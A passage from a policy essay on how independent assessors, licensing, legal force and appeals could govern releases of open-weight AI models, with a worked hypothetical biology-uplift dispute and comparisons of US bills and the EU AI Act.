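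Musk compared this to the film industry, which avoids government censorship by rating its own films. That comparison should worry open-weight developers, because the big Hollywood studios' trade association runs the American ratings system with cinema owners, and independent film-makers have long complained that the system rates their films more harshly than the studios' films.

Ehsan also objects that a reviewer could train a cheaper model on a competitor's answers, and that a company that ignored a rival's written warning could face enormous liability if something went wrong. Two dominant laboratories might also approve each other's models while making it harder for anyone else to enter the market. Copying matters less for an open model that will be public within days, but it would still matter if the assessor refused the release, because the reviewer would have studied a model that nobody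 else could get.

For now, the large companies have agreed to a more conventional arrangement, hiring outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Hired auditors are less likely to sabotage a competitor, but hiring them brings back the problem of companies choosing and paying their own judges.

Closed-model companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate the dangers of an open competitor. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies have also lobbied for government requirements to cover trailing competitors such as Meta. Their technical criticisms may still be right, and a company that wants to find a fault may search harder than a neutral assessor would.

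A closed-model company can therefore be a useful critic of an open release, as long as it has no vote in the assessment. It should run its tests on the assessor's computers and hand over everything it finds, including results that favour the developer. The assessor should rely on a finding only after reproducing it. The team arguing for release needs enough computing power to respond, or a rich company could produce objections faster than volunteers could check them. Open-weight developers should also be able to review closed models, which would discourage closed-model companies from proposing standards they could not meet.

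### A worked dispute about biology

Suppose a developer wants to publish an open model called Heron. The rules forbid releasing a model that raises beginners' success rate by more than 10 percentage points on a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. The assessor removes Heron's refusals and recruits 60 biology graduates. Fifteen of the 30 who use Heron succeed, compared with nine of the 30 who have only a search engine. The difference is 20 percentage points, so the draft report recommends blocking the release.

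The reviewer named by open-source developers says the comparison group should have used Finch, the best open model already available to download. In a small earlier study, 43% of beginners succeeded with Finch, and using that figure as the baseline would reduce Heron's contribution to 7 percentage points. A reviewer arguing for refusal replies that the participants in the earlier study were more experienced, and that Finch's safeguards are harder to remove than Heron's.

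Both reviewers have overlooked a more basic problem, the small sample. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 24 points, so the result is compatible with Heron giving no help or adding more than 40 points.

The reviewers agree on a larger test with three groups of 200 people, using a simulated laboratory because they could not find enough real lab benches. They also agree to remove the refusals from both models. The open-source reviewer promises to drop the objection if Heron beats Finch by at least 15 points, and the other reviewer promises to accept release if the gap is 5 points or less.

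| Group | Success rate | Heron's lead | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 31% | 21 points | 9 points |
| Finch | 46% | 6 points | 10 points |
| Heron | 52% | – | – |

The new test shows that Heron helps much more than a search engine, as the draft said, but that Finch already provides most of that help. The test doesn't show whether Heron's lead over Finch is below the 10-point limit, because the true lead could be anywhere from about −4 to 16 points. Cutting the margin of error to 3 points would take about 2,100 people in each group. The 6-point result also falls between the results at which the two reviewers promised to concede, so neither has to.

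The remaining questions are largely about values:

- Should Finch count? The open-source reviewer says that refusing Heron would protect almost nobody. The other reviewer says that publishing Finch was a mistake, and that one mistake should not justify another.
- Who bears the burden of proof? If the developer must show that the added risk is below 10 points, Heron fails. If the assessor must show that it is above 10, Heron passes.
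- How much should benefits count? Heron might help thousands of legitimate biologists, and no test of beginners can say how much extra risk that is worth.

Experts could still argue about whether the simulated laboratory resembles a real one, but the panel could no longer treat the original 20 points as a scientific verdict. It would have to choose a baseline and a burden of proof, unless the law already specified them.

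### What adversarial review costs

The Heron dispute might take twelve weeks: two for the first objections, eight for the new test and two for replies. That is a long time for an open model that may soon be out of date. Closed competitors would benefit from the delay, so their reviewers would have a reason to keep asking for tests. An assessor could allow each side one new test, and only if a plausible result would change the decision. A model far below the threshold shouldn't need a full review.

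Arguing for a side can also harden people's positions. The forecasters in the AI risk study barely changed their views, even though nobody was paying them to win. An advocate employed by a company would probably concede less. This matters less if the panel makes the decision, because the teams then only have to inform the panel, not persuade each other. The assessor could still ask both teams to list the claims they accept, and the panel could give less weight to a team that never concedes.

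The hardest problem is that outsiders can check a model only if it is published. A reviewer who argues against release can therefore exaggerate with less risk of being embarrassed than one who argues for it.

An assessor could reduce this imbalance by keeping a secure copy of every refused model. When a comparable open model appeared, independent testers could run both and publish how accurate each reviewer's predictions had been. The testers could check claims about the refused model's capabilities, such as how much it helped beginners, but they could not show that releasing it would have been safe, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 1,000.

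## Licensing, legal force and appeal

A developer can ignore an assessment, even one that has held up under adversarial review, unless the law gives it some force. The more legal force it has, the more it matters who licensed the assessor, who has to prove what, and where a developer can appeal.

### Four powers over a release

Controlling model releases involves setting the release threshold, testing the model, deciding whether the developer may release it, and hearing appeals. One agency could hold all four powers, or a legislature could give each to a different body.

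People who both set the threshold and test models can move the threshold after seeing a score. Testers who also decide whether a model is released may overstate what a measurement shows to justify a decision they have already made. An official who hears appeals against their own decisions has a reason to reject the appeals.

Separating the powers slows decisions. If a laboratory tests a model for six weeks, a panel deliberates for three and a tribunal spends five on the appeal, the developer waits 14 weeks. A single agency that began deliberating during the tests and reviewed its own work might finish in eight. Separation also makes it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. If an approved model helps someone start an epidemic, the panel can blame the laboratory for missing the danger, and the laboratory can blame the legislature for setting the threshold too high. A single agency could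 not shift the blame, which would make it more careful but probably also too reluctant to approve models.

Appeals are the easiest power to give to a separate body, because they cause delay only when somebody objects. Setting the threshold is also easy to separate, since it rarely needs to be done. Separating testing from the decision slows down every case, so it may be worthwhile only for models near the threshold.

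### Advice, certificates and vetoes

| | Published advice | Certificate | Binding veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a bad result | Bad publicity | Loss of a benefit, such as protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts | The developer may not publish |
| Who must prove their case | The assessor, to its readers | The developer, who applies for the certificate | Whoever the law names |
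| Result if the evidence is inconclusive | Release | Release without a certificate | Depends on the burden of proof |

The British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 was advice that Moonshot was free to ignore. Wrong advice does little harm to a developer, but if a developer ignores correct advice and releases the weights, nobody can recall them.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a system closer to a certificate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes an arrangement in which government sets safety goals, competing licensed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain trust and "legal clarity".

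Opting in may not be very voluntary. If banks and hospitals refuse uncertified models, a company that sells services based on its open weights will need a certificate, while an anonymous group that only wants downloads can do without one. A certificate covers only the weights the assessor examined. If the certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, the law must state whether that protection covers harm from copies modified by others.

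When an assessment body has a veto, the burden of proof decides any case in which the evidence is inconclusive, as in the invented dispute over Heron. A regulator could approve a closed model, watch what happened, and withdraw it if necessary. Open weights can't be recalled once they are released, which is a good reason to put the burden on the developer.

No developer can prove that nobody will ever find a way to make its model dangerous, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A fairer rule would require the developer to pass a fixed list of tests, including fine-tuning attacks with a stated budget. After that, the assessor would have to show a specific reason to refuse a licence.

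### The bills before Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included IVOs in a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill that also includes IVOs and has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft in the autumn, which Politico published on 16 October, but none of the three texts is law.

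| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses assessors | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Nobody; evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Conflict rules | CAISI must write rules to keep IVOs independent of the AI industry | The Under Secretary must write similar rules, and Congress's watchdog reports on IVOs' independence every year | Payment must not depend on the results |
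| Open weights | No exemption; publishing weights can trigger a public risk report | The same | No exemption reported |
| Legal force | Fines and court orders for breaking the rules, but no power to block a model for being dangerous | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce can ask a federal court to block a model |
| Appeal | No special procedure | A hearing at Commerce, then the federal courts in Washington | A judge decides every question from the start |

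Both House texts call a developer's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and neither sets a numerical threshold for release. An open-weight developer can therefore at least argue that its model would help researchers. Each IVO proposes its own tests and methods, which the government approves when it grants the licence. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. That makes sense when tests go out of date within months. But two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a developer starting a training run could not look up the result it needs.

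The rules for revoking a licence could make IVOs too strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough solution. No ground for revocation directly covers condemning a safe model, so an IVO can protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. But the developer chooses the IVO, so a harsh one may lose customers, and the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. There is no reason to expect these opposing pressures to cancel out.

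The conflict-of-interest rules are promising for open-weight developers because they require independence from the AI industry as a whole. An IVO in which a competitor held a large stake should fail that test. The bill has weaker rules for the separate auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety plans, barring financial ties to the developer that hires them but not to its competitors.

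### What the FRONTIER Act would mean for open weights

The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs only for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $5 billion in the past three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Meta would easily meet the financial thresholds, but a university group or small open-weight laboratory would not. The June draft had a much lower threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

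The computing limit is a bigger problem. Officials could raise it with 180 days' notice but could never lower it. This would protect developers from a stricter limit later, but it would also let the rule become steadily weaker. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover those models unless Congress lowered the limit.

The two House texts also differ on marginal risk. Under the June draft, help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's open model already gives the same help. The FRONTIER Act keeps that phrase but also exempts information that people can find from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that textbooks and websites count towards the baseline but other AI models do not. New models would then no longer raise the baseline,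 but a developer could be blocked from publishing something that people can already download. A court might have to decide how the two phrases fit together.

The bill lists publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which means that the developer must publish a report on the model's risks, but it could post the report and the weights at the same moment. An IVO with continuing access might have warned the government about a very large developer's plans, but the government might get no warning about a smaller developer's. This hardly matters for closed models, because the government can still suspend the service, but the bill should require notice some weeks before a developer publishes weights.

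The June draft required officials to consult the open-source community, among other groups, when writing the rules. The July bill has no such requirement, so open-source developers would have to comment on proposed rules like anyone else.

### Anthropic's draft and the Massachusetts proposal

Anthropic's draft bill covers similar catastrophes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

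Commerce could not act on that report by itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal judge, who would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Critics object that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from releasing the model. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove the risk, but the wording still favours release.

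An open-weight developer that distrusts officials might prefer a judge, whom the president can't dismiss. However, the procedure suits open weights poorly. Unless the judge froze the release immediately, the developer could publish the weights during the case, and a ruling against it would then achieve little.

Under this draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a "qualified" evaluator, but qualification is hard to guarantee if evaluators vouch for themselves. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill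 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

Massachusetts may act before Congress does. A proposal put to the state Senate would make AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The House bills require a report every six months. Frequent checks suit closed models, which companies keep changing. A later check of published weights, which don't change, can reveal new uses that attackers have found, but the weights can't be recalled. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on AI developers, so it would probably override the Massachusetts proposal.

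### How a developer could appeal

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed appeal procedure of the American proposals:

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order suspending a model. The developer first gets a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
3. Commerce must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days. The Secretary has to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
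4. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding of danger.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The order normally stays in force during the case.

This is much better than the White House framework, which gives developers no appeal. The right to see the evidence is especially valuable. But the Secretary issues the order, can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on the appeal, so the first independent review comes from the court. Except on constitutional grounds, no judge can examine the order until it becomes final, which could take up to 45 days. The judge then decides whether the Secretary acted lawfully and reasonably, without rerunning the tests. A developer could survive a 45-day delay, but a few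 90-day renewals could make its model obsolete.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal is right for open weights, because a developer that published the weights while waiting could not undo the release if it lost the appeal. An order issued after publication is much less effective. It covers modified versions of the model but binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly acting with them, so a stranger who downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them independently would not violate it.

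The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction that officials imposed for that reason. This should discourage improvised bans, though officials could still claim a different reason, such as protecting American industry.

A developer has no right of appeal against an IVO's report. The developer gets 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the same IVO then has seven days to judge that response. The developer must also publish a summary of the report, which could drive away customers even if the report is wrong. The government can order another assessment to check the findings, but the developer can't insist on one. The developer should have the right to a second assessment by a different IVO that neither side chose.

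Appeals can also bias a system towards release. Only a refused developer has much reason to appeal, so errors that favoured the developer go uncorrected. If officials had to approve each release, a public advocate could have ten days to challenge an approval before the developer published the weights.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission most of the four powers. The Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers have a right to be heard, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's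 courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The EU AI Act does not require approval before release. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must prove it. The Commission can also designate other models. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess such a designation only after six months and only with new reasons, which is a long wait for an open-weight model. The power to recall a model also has little effect once people have downloaded the weights.

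Developers of open-source models can skip some of the paperwork if the weights and basic information about the model are public under a free licence, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This exemption doesn't cover models that carry systemic risk, which face the same duties whether they are open or closed, including testing and risk reduction. The White House framework, by contrast, exempts open models whatever their capabilities.

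Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the European Commission and can alert it to a dangerous model, though its alerts are not binding. Members must be independent of every AI provider, take no instructions from anyone and publish their interests. The independence requirement treats open and closed companies alike. The Act also covers models that their developers give away, so on a strict reading a university that publishes one is a provider, and the requirement could exclude some of the academics who know most about open weights.

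Outside evaluators get their role mainly from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for a suitable evaluator and fails to find one. The companies choose the evaluators. Among well-known publishers of open weights, Mistral signed the Code in 2025 and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to Meta.

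The European system has clearer rules and a more independent appeals process than the American one. However, the Commission, which is also trying to help Europe's AI industry grow, can change the computing threshold, test a model and decide what happens to it. A developer that suspected it of favouring European companies would have to rely on the courts.

### Several private assessors or one public agency

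Supporters of IVOs argue that they are quicker and safer than a single regulator. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls private organisations "inherently more agile". Fathom says its model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. If there are several testers, nobody can control every verdict by capturing one.

This is true, but it matters which mistakes one wants to avoid. Suppose each assessor, public or private, has an independent 10% chance of being lax enough to approve any model, and otherwise catches every dangerous one. Developers submit ten dangerous models over several years.

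| Arrangement | Chance that at least one dangerous model gets approved |
|---|---|
| One public agency | 10% |
| Five private assessors, with one assigned to each model by lot | 37% |
| Five private assessors, and developers can find and choose a lax one | 41% |
| Five private assessors, with two assigned by lot who must both approve | 6% |

A single lax agency would approve all ten models, while five assessors assigned by lot would almost never do so. But having five assessors makes it more likely that at least one is lax, and a developer can't recall even one dangerous open-weight model. Requiring two approvals solves most of that problem but puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage. If each assessor also has a 10% chance of being biased against these developers, requiring a second approval raises their chance of facing at least one biased assessor from 10% to 19%.

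Europe has used competing private assessors for medical devices, with worrying results. Manufacturers of riskier devices choose and pay their assessor, a "notified body" authorised by a national government. One of these, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, but the assessor had announced its inspections in advance. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with serious design faults and found an assessor prepared to approve it.

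The EU then made it harder to become a notified body. When the new rules took effect in 2021, only about 20 organisations had qualified, and the queues grew so long that the EU later extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Licensing AI assessors could cause the same problems. Loose licensing would encourage developers to shop for a lenient assessor, while strict licensing could leave so few assessors that an open-weight model might be out of date before its assessment began.

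Competition between assessors may not improve their assessments. It usually improves a service because customers notice when the service is bad, but here the customer is a developer that wants to pass, and even the licensor may struggle to tell a good assessor from a poor one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they should. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are good.

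Having many private assessors also gives less independence from government than one might expect, because the same official licenses all of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, that official is an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary. An Under Secretary who wanted to block open models could license only IVOs whose methods assumed an extremely skilled attacker. An Under Secretary could also prevent any checks by licensing nobody, because developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licence is issued. In the June draft, the requirement began a year after the law passed, so developers would have been in breach if no IVO existed by then. That draft also made CAISI responsible for licensing, as well as for speeding up the adoption of AI and maintaining American leadership.

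A public agency has no clients to please, but the vaccine committee and the auditing board show how quickly a government can replace the people in charge. Private assessors would keep their staff and methods when an administration changed, provided that the new officials could not revoke their licences without good reason. Fixed terms for the licensor, written reasons for each revocation and a quick appeal to a court would help prevent arbitrary revocations. The annual report on IVOs' independence would also help, because the watchdog that writes it works for Congress, though the watchdog could not restore a licence.
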